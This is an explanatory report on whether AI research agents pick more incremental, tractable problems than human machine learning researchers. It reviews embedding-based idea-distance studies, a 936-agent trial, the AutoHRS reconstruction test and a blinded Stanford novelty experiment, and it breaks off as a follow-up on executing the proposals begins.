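# Whether AI research agents are more incremental than human machine learning researchers

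## What is being compared, and the four views

AI research agents are programs that do machine learning research with little human help. Each is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The program around it lets the model search the literature, write and run code, and read and report the results. Companies and universities have built several such systems since 2024, and a common complaint is that they pick small, safe problems. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who is otherwise fairly optimistic about them, worries in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* that AI-generated studies of low quality and little originality could fill the literature. Judging the complaint requires care because agents are rarely free to choose any problem, and people pick small problems too.

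### What an agent does, and who decides what

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada, carries out the whole research process, from idea to paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases. The system first builds an archive of research directions within a subfield that the user names. For each direction, it writes a title, an explanation of why the direction is interesting and an experimental plan. It then searches a database of papers and discards any idea too similar to published work.

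The system then runs experiments, takes notes after each one in the style of a laboratory journal, and plots the results. If it has to write code from scratch, it gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, carries out the research plan, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. At each stage it tries many variants and carries the best one forward. It then fills in a conference paper template section by section, with up to 20 rounds of searching for works to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper under the guidelines of a major conference.

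The operators who run an agent always decide something in advance. Users of The AI Scientist choose the subfield and may supply a code template that reproduces a training run from a popular algorithm. When Yamada and colleagues submitted the system's papers to a workshop, they prompted it with the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but they did not edit the papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) fixed the question much more tightly. They gave an agent the research question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and further credit for GPUs. In this setup, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent chose the hypotheses and experiments, and the paper's original authors graded the results.

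Operators can also set a goal and leave the ideas to the agent. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) told their agents to raise accuracy on a mathematics benchmark through reasoning and prompt engineering, and the agents came up with the techniques. A much larger trial appeared in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks, and that the human operators set hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that the agents picked the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses.

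Of these choices, the starting code probably matters most here. Jr. AI Scientist is a system that receives an existing paper and tries to improve on it, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) acknowledges that some incremental progress is "inevitable" under that design. *Scientist World* (2026) has two modes with the same compute budget. In one, the model receives a working method to improve, and in the other, it receives no source code and has to design a method from scratch. An agent that improves a method when told to do so reveals very little about which problems it would choose on its own.

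Commercial use shows a similar tendency. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company's "automated research intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction, and high-level planning is a minimal part of what the agents produce.

### Four meanings of "incremental"

Research is incremental if it changes little in what people had already asked, done or known. This loose definition covers four different things, and studies of agents measure all of them under similar names.

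One is closeness to earlier work. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) give each agent five seed papers as raw material for a new idea. They use numerical representations of the texts to measure the idea's distance from those papers, which they call exploration distance. This measure reflects subject matter and vocabulary, so an idea could be close to its seed papers and still contain a step that nobody had thought of.

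Another is asking an old question with a new method. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, score ideas for "methodological novelty", which depends on how much of the proposed method earlier papers have applied to the same research task. An idea can score very well even if hundreds of people have worked on its question for a decade.

A set of ideas can also be bunched together, even when no single idea in it is dull. A thousand agents might each propose something sensible and still leave most of a field unexplored. Tang and Yang measure this with exploration breadth, the typical distance between the ideas in a set.

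Finally, a result can be incremental in the sense that it changes little in what other researchers do. This can't be observed until some time has passed, so for new machine-generated ideas Tang and Yang use a proxy, the citation record of the human papers that most resemble each idea. This sense is worth separating from closeness to earlier work. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), an analysis of 41 million articles, computes a paper's novelty and its disruption separately. Disruption, as usually measured, is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the works it built on. Conference review forms similarly score originality and significance separately.

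An invented example may help. Suppose a researcher, human or machine, works on forgetting: a neural network that learns a second task gets worse at the first. A familiar remedy is a regularizer, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. Write L(θ) for the error on the new task, θᵢ for the network's weights and θᵢ⁰ for the values those weights had after the first task. Training then minimises

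L(θ) + λ · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

so that every weight pays a price for moving, and λ sets the price. Our researcher throws out the sum. In its place goes a penalty on any change in the order in which the network ranks its possible answers to old examples, with a formula taken from the statistics of elections.

The question is thoroughly incremental, since everyone in the area already wants to reduce forgetting, but the method is not if nobody has applied election statistics to the problem before. Whether the idea counts as close to earlier work depends on who or what measures it. An expert might find the mechanism surprising, while a program that compares abstracts would rate the paper as similar to others about forgetting, regularizers and the usual benchmarks. A single idea can't show bunching, but the agent's ideas would be bunched if its next forty proposals were also penalties for forgetting.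 The effect on other researchers is unknown, since the new term might become standard in training code, or it might improve a benchmark by a fraction of a point and fall out of use.

Work can also stay very close to what came before and still have a large effect. For example, if a researcher kept the old formula but found that forgetting nearly stops when λ is a thousand times larger than people had assumed it should be, the whole field might change its practice.

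### Tractable problems

The complaint about "safe" problems is slightly different. A tractable problem is one a researcher can expect to finish with the resources available. The regularizer project is tractable because the benchmarks exist and a single run might take an hour. Tractable problems are often incremental, but not always, since an important question can sometimes be tested easily. An incremental problem can also be intractable, for instance if the next small gain needs a training run that only three companies can afford.

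Tractability-seeking means choosing problems mainly because the researcher can finish them, at the expense of importance. A finished paper does not reveal why the researcher chose its problem, so to establish tractability-seeking one would want to see the problems the researcher considered and dropped. This is easier to study in agents than in people, because agents can leave complete logs of their deliberations and people mostly do not.

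### Conferences, workshops and preprints

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS and ICLR are among the most prestigious. Authors submit full papers, reviewers score them on criteria such as quality, clarity, originality and significance, and the organisers accept a minority. ICLR accepted 32% in 2025, according to Yamada and colleagues. Whether a paper is accepted depends partly on which reviewers it gets, and NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers to measure this effect.

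Workshops are smaller events on a single theme, attached to a main conference. They welcome short or preliminary papers and have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference. The ICLR workshop that received The AI Scientist's papers accepted 70% of submissions and specifically invited work on ideas that had failed.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before or without peer review. arXiv, the largest preprint server, hosts both papers that later win prizes and papers that no conference would accept. Schmidgall and Moor built AgentRxiv, a similar server only for AI agents, so that agents can upload reports and search one another's work.

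### Which humans?

The choice of human baseline, meaning the people or papers the agents are compared with, can settle the answer before anything is measured. Graduate students are the lowest baseline. Scientific American reports one estimate that a student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Workshop authors as a group are a somewhat higher baseline, since they include experienced researchers with preliminary results. The typical main-conference paper is higher still because it has passed a stricter review, though most people in the field won't remember it in five years. The best conference papers are the highest baseline. A critic who points out that no agent has invented anything like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is using a baseline that nearly every human researcher also fails to meet.

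Some studies use other baselines. Tang and Yang compare agents' ideas with later human papers that cite at least one of the same seed papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares populations of agents with whole research communities. This seems a reasonable way to study bunching, but it cannot show how an agent compares with any particular person.

### A matched comparison

In a matched comparison, agents and people have the same question, starting material, time, compute, selection and judges. Few studies come close to matching all six, and each mismatch can distort the result differently.

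Two tests come close to giving agents and humans the same question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which agents try to match the gains of a recent human-authored method that the models had never seen. The other test is the shadow evaluation of Kirgis and colleagues. But in both cases the human researchers chose their own question, perhaps because they already had some idea of the answer, while the agents were assigned it. It is also hard to give both sides the same starting material. Tang and Yang let their agents retrieve only papers that were available when the seed papers came out, but a language model may have seen later work during its training.

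Time and compute are hard to equalise because agents and people use them differently. The AI Scientist produced a passable workshop paper in 15 hours for about $140, as Jeff Clune, one of its developers, estimated in Scientific American. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) estimates that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model calls, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, the same money buys nearly forty agent-hours for each human hour, and it isn't obvious whether equal money or equal hours is the fairer match. The same study collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not test and revise them, while the agents could iterate. The paper sensibly does not treat this as a direct comparison.

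Selection is the filtering of papers before they are compared. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Most human papers have also been filtered, by a supervisor's criticism and by the author's decision to abandon other projects. Lastly, judges should apply the same standards to both groups without knowing which papers an AI wrote. The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way.

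### The four views

Tang and Yang think agents are more incremental than people. They write that current agents seem "better suited to local elaboration than to broadening scientific exploration". The team behind the 936-agent trial takes a similar view and thinks original scientific questions still have to come from human researchers.

Other researchers argue that agents' ideas are at least as novel as people's. They usually cite a 2025 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated ideas from both. Their claim is about research proposals, and they concede that the agents' proposals are a little harder to carry out. Yu and colleagues, who summarise that work, distinguish agents prompted to be bold from the idea-generating stage of systems like The AI Scientist. One could therefore accept the claim about proposals and still doubt that finished AI papers are novel.

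A third view is that ordinary human machine learning research is just as incremental, so the complaint about agents applies equally to the rest of the field. This view seems to have no prominent advocate in quite this form. The closest is Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a lot of AI research consists of running variations of existing experiments with different parameters.

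Clark more clearly represents the view that the field advances by small steps. He thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. People take a system that works, make it larger, fix what breaks and make it larger again, with rare exceptions such as the transformer. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may be able to automate its own development without them. Schmidgall and Moor also write that scientific progress rarely comes from a single "Eureka" moment.

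These views are partly compatible. Samuel Schmidgall co-wrote that sentence and also co-led the 936-agent trial, and someone can consistently believe both that agents take smaller steps than people and that small steps add up. The main disagreement is over two questions. The first is whether any gap between agents and people remains in a matched comparison. If it doesn't, the small steps reflect the prompts, the budgets or the habits of the field, and Tang and Yang's conclusion would need a different explanation. The second is when it is a mistake to prefer tractable problems. A finished small result is often worth more than an unfinished large one, but if everyone in a field, people and agents alike, reasons that way, its most important questions could go unstudied for a long time.

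## The view that agents are more incremental

The evidence for this view comes from different stages of research. Tang and Yang measured agents' proposals before anyone had tested them. The 936-agent trial compared finished agent studies with human papers. AutoHRS tested whether agents given the reading behind some of the most highly rated machine learning papers of 2026 would arrive at the same ideas. In all three, the agents seem to stay closer to existing work than people do, but it is often unclear how much of the gap comes from the agents and how much from how the comparison was set up.

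### How to measure the distance between ideas

Tang and Yang use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts on similar subjects. Each list represents an arrow of length one. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For lists e₁ and e₂, this cosine is e₁ · e₂, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cosine distance between the two texts is 1 − e₁ · e₂.

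Real embeddings are much longer, but two numbers per text are enough for an example. Suppose paper A is (1, 0), paper B is (0.6, 0.8) and a new idea X is (0.8, 0.6). Then A · B = 0.6, so the two papers are 0.4 apart. X is 0.2 from A and only 0.04 from B.

Exploration breadth is the average distance over all pairs in a set. For n ideas,

Breadth = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

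The set of A, B and X has a breadth of (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.21. A set of nearly identical ideas would have a breadth close to 0.

Exploration distance needs a midpoint for the five seed papers. Tang and Yang add up the five arrows and rescale the sum to length one. The result is the centroid c, and they measure each idea x against it:

c = (e₁ + … + e₅) / ‖e₁ + … + e₅‖

Distance(x) = 1 − eₓ · c

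If A and B were the only seeds, c would be about (0.89, 0.45). X would be 0.016 from c, while A and B would each be 0.106 from it. An idea that blends its seed papers can therefore be closer to the centroid than the seeds are, even if the blend is new and clever.

### Machine learning alone, then twelve fields

Tang and Yang have produced two versions of their study, which report different numbers because they use different data. The first version covers only AI and machine learning. They grouped papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, into 19 research areas by shared references. They then ran three agent systems and a plain one-step prompt on six open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. This produced 37,802 usable ideas.

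The agents' ideas from the same area had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the system and the model, compared with 0.77 for human papers in those areas, so the agents' ideas were noticeably less varied. They were also closer to their seeds, with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for later human papers that cited at least two of the same five seeds.

Ideas from different models, or from different agent systems, were almost as similar to one another (0.81 to 0.84) as ideas from a single model, so running all six models would have added little variety.

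The later version has 219,655 ideas from 12 fields, ranging from computer science to sociology. It adds a fourth agent system, a reimplementation of Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. The agents' ideas were about 8% less spread out than human papers (average breadth of 0.554 versus 0.599) and about a fifth closer to the seed papers than later human papers were (average distance of 0.322 versus 0.410).

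In computer science, the field closest to this report's subject, the gap was 0.032 for breadth and 0.069 for distance, and neither appears to be due to chance. In every field except mathematics, the agents' ideas were more bunched together than people's. These figures cannot be compared with those in the first version, because Tang and Yang changed the models, the fields and the rule for choosing human papers.

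For the later version, they had a language model rewrite every idea and every human paper into the same format, and they embedded only the research question and the method. This was sensible because proposals by language models tend to sound alike, and without the rewriting, their shared style could make proposals on different subjects look similar.

### Keywords and citations

In the later version, Tang and Yang also tested whether agents anticipate where a field is going. They took the 10% of keywords that appeared most often in a field's papers the following year and counted how many turned up in the agents' ideas. The ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for the later human papers.

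This difference is real, but it may not be a difference in originality. Papers on popular topics score higher on this measure, so an agent or a person who proposed something nobody would work on for another ten years would score badly. The human authors also wrote their papers after the seeds came out and could watch a trend forming, while the agents could only search literature from before the cut-off.

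The citation evidence seems weaker still. In the machine learning version, Tang and Yang looked for later human papers whose similarity to an agent's idea was above 0.9, and found 2,359 pairs. The human papers in those pairs had 50.4 citations on average, compared with 54.9 for papers from the same area and year. For ideas from The AI Scientist's idea generator, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At most one in sixteen of the nearly 38,000 ideas had a human counterpart this close.

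The later version scores every idea. Each human paper p with c citations gets

s(p) = log(1 + c) − the average of log(1 + citations) over the other papers from its area and year

and an idea's score is the average of s over the 20 human papers closest to it. In computer science the agents' ideas scored 0.161 below later human papers, the largest gap in any of the 12 fields. If the logarithms are natural ones, this corresponds to roughly 15% fewer citations among the neighbouring papers.

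How much this tells us depends on how well a paper's neighbours predict its own success. Tang and Yang checked this on 16,500 human papers and found a correlation of about 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in citations. The 20 neighbours also all date from the seed year or earlier, so an idea that opened a new area of research would get the score of the nearest older work.

### Old questions, new methods

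Tang and Yang checked whether each idea had a research question or a method that was absent from its five seed papers. In the later version, 10.5% of ideas had a new question and 90.4% had a new method. This is the finding closest to the common complaint about agents.

In one of their examples, the five seed papers dealt with graph neural networks, which learn from linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Most of the papers addressed the difficulty of passing information between items that are many links apart. One used random walks along the links, and another introduced Polynormer, a network that uses polynomials for a similar purpose. The one-step prompt produced "PolyWalker", which takes the random-walk approach and replaces one component with a Polynormer-style one. ResearchAgent, a system that works out a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, produced "PolyWalk-LR", which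 adds a component from a third seed paper.

These ideas are not copies, and one of them might work, but both rest on the assumption that the way to handle long-range dependencies in graphs is to build a somewhat better network. Neither would test, for example, whether the usual benchmarks need long-range information at all.

Tang and Yang give no matching percentages for human papers, so their two percentages don't show that people do anything different from agents. This is a serious gap in their case. Most human papers on long-range graph learning presumably also set out to improve long-range graph learning. The agents' 10.5% would be unremarkable if 12% of later human papers addressed a question absent from the seeds, but it would be the most damaging number in the study if the human figure were 40%.

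The 90.4% also needs care, because "new" only means absent from the titles and abstracts of five papers. In the machine learning version, Tang and Yang counted two questions or two methods as the same if their similarity was above 0.87, a threshold they set by inspecting examples. On that test, 85.1% of ideas had a question already present in the seeds, and 62.6% had methods already present. The two versions gave roughly similar results for questions but very different results for methods, which suggests that the share of "new" methods depends a good deal on how one decides whether two methods match, or perhaps on the field.

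To check the labels in the later version, Tang and Yang had three language models judge the ideas independently. All three agreed on 74.0% of the labels for questions and 77.6% of those for methods. This level of agreement is respectable, but the three judges belong to the same model families as most of the models that wrote the ideas. A check of a hundred cases by a few human experts would have been more convincing.

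### What the agents were asked to do

Some of the closeness to the seeds probably comes from the prompts, which also encourage the model to build on existing work. The one-step prompt asks for an idea "grounded in the literature above". ResearchAgent's prompt describes the main seed paper as the study that the model should "enhance or build upon" and tells the model to keep it as "the focal point". Every prompt does ask for novelty, as Tang and Yang stress. Agent Laboratory's, for instance, asks for an idea "unlike anything seen before".

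The prompts also favour tractable problems. The AI Scientist's prompt tells the model to think "out of the box" but rules out anything an academic lab could not afford. Agent Laboratory's prompt specifies "a very simple experiment". A conscientious graduate student with these instructions would also stay near the five papers and propose something small. A useful test would be to prompt the same agents to find a question that none of the seed papers addresses. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the models tend towards incremental work on their own or are following instructions.

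The human side of the comparison has the opposite problem. In the later version, a human paper counts as follow-on work if it cites just one of the five seeds, whereas the agents had to build on all five. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to name the source of a dataset. A paper on protein folding that mentions one of the graph papers in passing would lie far from the centroid of all five, but that distance would not be evidence of imagination.

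The first version required two citations, and the agents' ideas were still closer to the seeds, at 0.92 against 0.88. The gap therefore doesn't depend entirely on the one-citation rule, though two shared references are still a loose connection.

Another common objection is that the models were weak. They had between 0.8 billion and 35 billion parameters in the first version and between 8 billion and 35 billion in the later one, which is small by current standards. If lack of ability caused the bunching, it should ease as models grow. Tang and Yang found that the bunching was stable across sizes in the first version, but none of those models was large, so this is only weak evidence against the objection.

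The later version includes one proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Because of cost, Tang and Yang ran it only on a sample of seed sets from 2022, for a total of 2,400 runs, compared with 57,600 for each open-weight model. As an alternative measure of breadth, they report the average distance of ideas from the centre of their research area. This was 0.303 for GPT-5.4, 0.319 to 0.340 for the open-weight models, and 0.362 for human papers.

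The ideas from GPT-5.4, the strongest model, lay closest to their own centre, but this could be largely because there were fewer of them. Each idea shifts the centre towards itself, and the shift is larger when there are fewer ideas, so a small sample tends to lie closer to its centre. Even so, the result gives no sign that a stronger model's ideas are more spread out.

### Finished studies by 936 agents

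Agents that choose their own hypotheses and have weeks to pursue them might behave quite differently from agents that are given five abstracts and asked for one idea. The 936-agent trial is the largest test of this so far. Its organisers, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, described it in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) dates the preprint to 19 November and reports that it has not been peer reviewed.

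The trial avoids some of the weaknesses of the proposal study. The agents did not start from a fixed set of seed papers, and about two-thirds of them ran on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Maier. But the trial's scale was modest, since most of the experiments trained or examined open-weight models of at most 14 billion parameters.

The organisers compared the agents' work with human research in two ways. For the broader comparison, they matched 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints from the same months and removed the names of the authors. Two of Google's Gemini models then read the full texts and scored them out of ten. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the averages:

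| Criterion | Agent studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |

People did better than the agents on novelty and significance, but the agents' lead on rigour was much larger. If these were the only figures, a reasonable summary would be that the agents' work was more careful but slightly less original.

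The agents' results differed greatly between laboratories. The trial began with one laboratory, which ran its agents through a structured process for replicating results, and then expanded to five laboratories and later to 35. Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human preprints in their overall scores. One would expect a process built around replication to produce rigorous papers with few new ideas, so some of the 0.4-point gap in novelty may reflect how one laboratory organised its agents.

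Novelty scores from language models are also hard to interpret. The judges read only text, and the trial itself produced evidence against text-only judging. Maier writes that all 21 configurations of text-only AI judges failed a simple check against text with its words scrambled. In the agents' own journal, text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

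The AI judges rated the human papers higher on novelty, which a bias toward machine-written papers can't easily explain. If the judges do have that bias, the true gap could be larger than 0.4. Still, a difference this small needs confirmation from human experts.

### A closer look at continual learning

The organisers' other comparison gives a much starker result. It covers continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, which was the agents' largest research thread. The organisers compared the agents' 125 core studies on the subject with 166 human papers that major machine learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

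The organisers found that 20% of the agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting. For the human papers, Maier gives 90% and Times Higher Education gives 89%. The organisers also found that 11% of the agent studies and 76% of the human papers proposed a remedy that beat the strongest existing method.

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and went no further. Where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. This suggests that the agents could find something out but did not make it useful beyond their own set-up, which is a more specific criticism than low novelty.

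The same trial yields a gap of 0.4 points out of ten and a gap of 70 percentage points because the two comparisons use very different human baselines. The first uses 202 preprints, which did not have to pass any review. The second uses 166 accepted papers, all of which had satisfied reviewers who look for originality and are unlikely to accept a paper that introduces nothing new. The agents' 125 studies had not been selected in this way, so the second comparison to some extent counts how many human papers have a property that helped them get into the sample.

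The two groups also had different incentives. Maier reports that agents earned the same credit for negative results as for positive ones, and that only 22.6% of all agent studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Human authors know that a conference is much more likely to accept a method that works. If they try five remedies and one succeeds, they write the paper about that one. An agent's honest report of a failed remedy is useful, but it counts against the agents in a tally of remedies that beat the strongest existing method.

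Even so, I doubt that conference selection explains all of the gap between 20% and 90%. The criterion was generous, since a new metric or problem setting was enough to meet it. Crediting negative results also doesn't prevent an agent from asking a new question and getting a negative answer.

There is also evidence from the agents' choice of topics. Times Higher Education quotes the organisers as saying that, without human direction, the agents "clustered around small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants". The small models probably reflect the hardware and budgets the laboratories set, since an agent with one graphics card can't study a giant model. The benchmark variants are harder to explain by budget, because a new question about a small model costs no more to investigate than a slight change to an old test.

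Contact with other agents did not obviously help. When the organisers of controlled trials showed agents one another's scores, the agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Chains of citations among the agents' papers were also no deeper than expected by chance, according to Maier. If the agents had been building steadily on one another's small results, the chains would probably have been longer.

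How much of this the agents did themselves is also uncertain. The laboratories reported how much people had intervened, and Soha notes that nobody has fully verified the laboratories' own reports. The agents would look more cautious than they are if an operator quietly steered one towards a manageable project, and more original than they are if an operator supplied a good idea.

### Recovering the ideas behind leading papers

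AutoHRS starts from ideas that people have already had. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 152 oral papers from ICLR 2026, the few accepted papers that the organisers pick for talks. (Shengyun Si is not the Chenglei Si who led the 2025 experiment in which experts rated ideas.) For each one, they gave an agent summaries of the papers that the oral paper cites and a broad direction such as "LLM Reasoning", then asked it for research ideas. The agent had no internet access and could propose any number of ideas.

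To score an idea, Si and colleagues broke the human idea down into a checklist of up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover the research problem, the gap in existing work, the motivation for the approach and the method. A language model then checked the agent's idea against the list, with 1 point for a match, half a point for a partial match and nothing otherwise. The points are averaged within each category, and the overall score is

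0.20 · problem + 0.25 · gap + 0.25 · motivation + 0.30 · method

A score of 1 means that the agent recovered every element of the human idea. The average over all ideas was 0.15. Taking only the best idea for each paper raises the average to 0.29, but this overstates how well the agents did, because Si and colleagues needed the human idea to identify the agent's best one.

The agents' best ideas matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem, but only 16% of those about the gap and 12% of those about the motivation or the method. The agents often worked out roughly what problem the human authors were working on, but seldom what those authors thought was wrong with existing work or how they addressed it.

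The type of paper also made a large difference. In small subsets of 20 papers each, the score was 0.49 for empirical analyses, 0.32 for new methods and 0.18 for benchmarks and evaluations. Designing a benchmark usually requires deciding that the field should measure something it currently ignores, and agents seem to have found this kind of decision hardest to recover. Agents also did better when the research direction was narrower, so part of the difficulty lay in choosing where to look.

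In a separate task, the agents were given a complete human idea and planned experiments for it. They scored 0.36, and Si and colleagues observed that the plans relied on popular models and standard metrics where the human authors had designed something for the specific question. This kind of caution would not show up in a comparison of ideas.

None of these scores measures incrementality directly, since an agent's idea would get the same low score whether it was dull or much bolder than the human one. More relevantly, Si and colleagues read 20 of the agents' ideas and judged that 17 consisted mainly of identifiable pieces from the papers provided, while none of the 20 corresponding human ideas did. They then had GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the one under test, classify all the agents' ideas, and it put 78.4% in this category.

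This result fits well with "PolyWalker" and its relatives, which all came from one other model, Google's Gemma 4, under different prompts. It is also the only result in the AutoHRS study that compares how people and agents form ideas, but the human side of the comparison includes only 20 papers. All 20 are oral papers, which reviewers select because they stand out. An ordinary accepted paper might well consist of pieces from its references too.

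The larger gap in the study is that no second human team attempted the task. A good research group that had not seen the paper might take the same references and the same two-word direction and come up with a fine idea that had almost nothing in common with the original. If such groups typically scored 0.3, the agents' 0.29 would be as good as human, but if they scored 0.7, the agents would be far behind. I'd guess the human score would be nearer 0.3, because one could write many different papers from a single reading list, but nobody has run the experiment.

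The scoring is reasonably sound for this purpose. On 20 examples, the checklist scores for ideas correlated at 0.70 with the judgments of three human annotators. But Si and colleagues chose the weights in the formula to make this correlation as high as possible. They probably tuned the weights on the same 20 examples, in which case the agreement on new examples would be somewhat lower.

Finally, the main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was well behind the best models by the time the study appeared. Si and colleagues chose it because it predated the ICLR papers, and a model that had seen those papers during training could recover the ideas from memory. Any test of this kind has the same limitation, because the human papers have to be newer than the model, and by the time people have written and reviewed the papers, the model is old. On a subset of the tasks, Si and colleagues also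 tried Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, which scored about the same.

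## The view that agents' ideas are at least as novel

The main evidence for this view is a Stanford University experiment reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). People and an agent wrote research proposals, and other researchers scored them without knowing who had written which. On average, they rated the agent's proposals as more novel. A follow-up by the same team has since weakened this result. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

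### The Stanford experiment

The team recruited 49 people to write one proposal each. Thirty-six were PhD students, nine were master's students, and four were not graduate students. The median writer had 10 papers and 125 citations. Writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five with the highest-scoring proposals received another $1,000.

All the proposals were about prompting, or finding better ways to word and structure the input to a language model. Prompting ideas take few resources to test, and the team already planned to test them. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy, and the agent wrote a proposal on the same topic. The team matched the topics partly because a language model might pick safer ones on its own, which they did not want to measure. This was reasonable for their purpose,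 but the comparison therefore left out topic choice, one of the differences that critics of agents complain about.

The agent searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic and discarded any that were too similar to earlier ones. Claude then ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. When the team tried this method on pairs of accepted and rejected ICLR submissions, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Reviewers received the 49 top-ranked ideas and a second set of 49 that one of the researchers chose by hand from the agent's output, with 17 ideas in both sets. The AI proposals were therefore selected from many candidates, while each person submitted a single idea.

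Everyone followed the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, after which experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones did no better than chance. The 79 reviewers were mostly PhD students and postdocs. They wrote 298 reviews, spent about half an hour on each, and gave these average scores out of ten:

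| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Several people reviewed each idea and some reviewers are harsher than others, so the reviews are not fully independent. The team therefore ran the comparison three times, treating each review, each idea and each reviewer in turn as one observation. For reviews and ideas they used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the error one would expect from sampling:

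t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

With one novelty score per idea and 49 ideas in each group, the agent's ideas averaged 5.62 (standard deviation 1.39) and people's ideas averaged 4.86 (standard deviation 1.26). This gives a t-statistic of about 2.8, and the p-value was 0.03 after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the team compared scores within each reviewer, the AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher. The novelty difference was significant in all three tests. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant in any of the tests and could easily be due to chance.

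The two groups' scores still overlap a good deal. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI proposal would score higher for novelty than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three.

The reviewers described the human proposals in much the same terms that critics use for agents. Some proposals applied a known technique to a new problem, and one added a single step to an existing method. One reviewer thought another human idea would probably work but would not be groundbreaking. Reviewers complained instead that the agent's proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or rested on unrealistic assumptions. The vagueness may have helped the agent's novelty scores, since reviewers can't easily say that a method already exists if they can't tell exactly what it is.

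### How strong was the human baseline?

After the writers had submitted their ideas, the team asked them to compare their idea with others they had worked on. On average, the writers placed the submitted idea in about the top 43%. Thirty-seven of them had come up with their idea during the study, and the other 12 already had one.

The experiment therefore compared the agent's best ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from researchers who were mostly still in training. It did not test the best idea a student has in a year, or what an experienced professor would propose. The researchers also had a reason to hold back, because they had agreed that whoever carried out an idea could take ownership of the project, and many people would not give away a really promising idea for $300.

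The baseline isn't extremely low, though, because the writers were comparing their submitted ideas with projects they had thought worth pursuing, and much machine learning research begins as a PhD student's ordinary project. But these are the writers' own estimates, made before anyone had tested the ideas.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out proposals from the earlier experiment. Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the agent had written it. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They had three months, received $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and worked for 103 hours on average. Each submitted code and a four-page paper.

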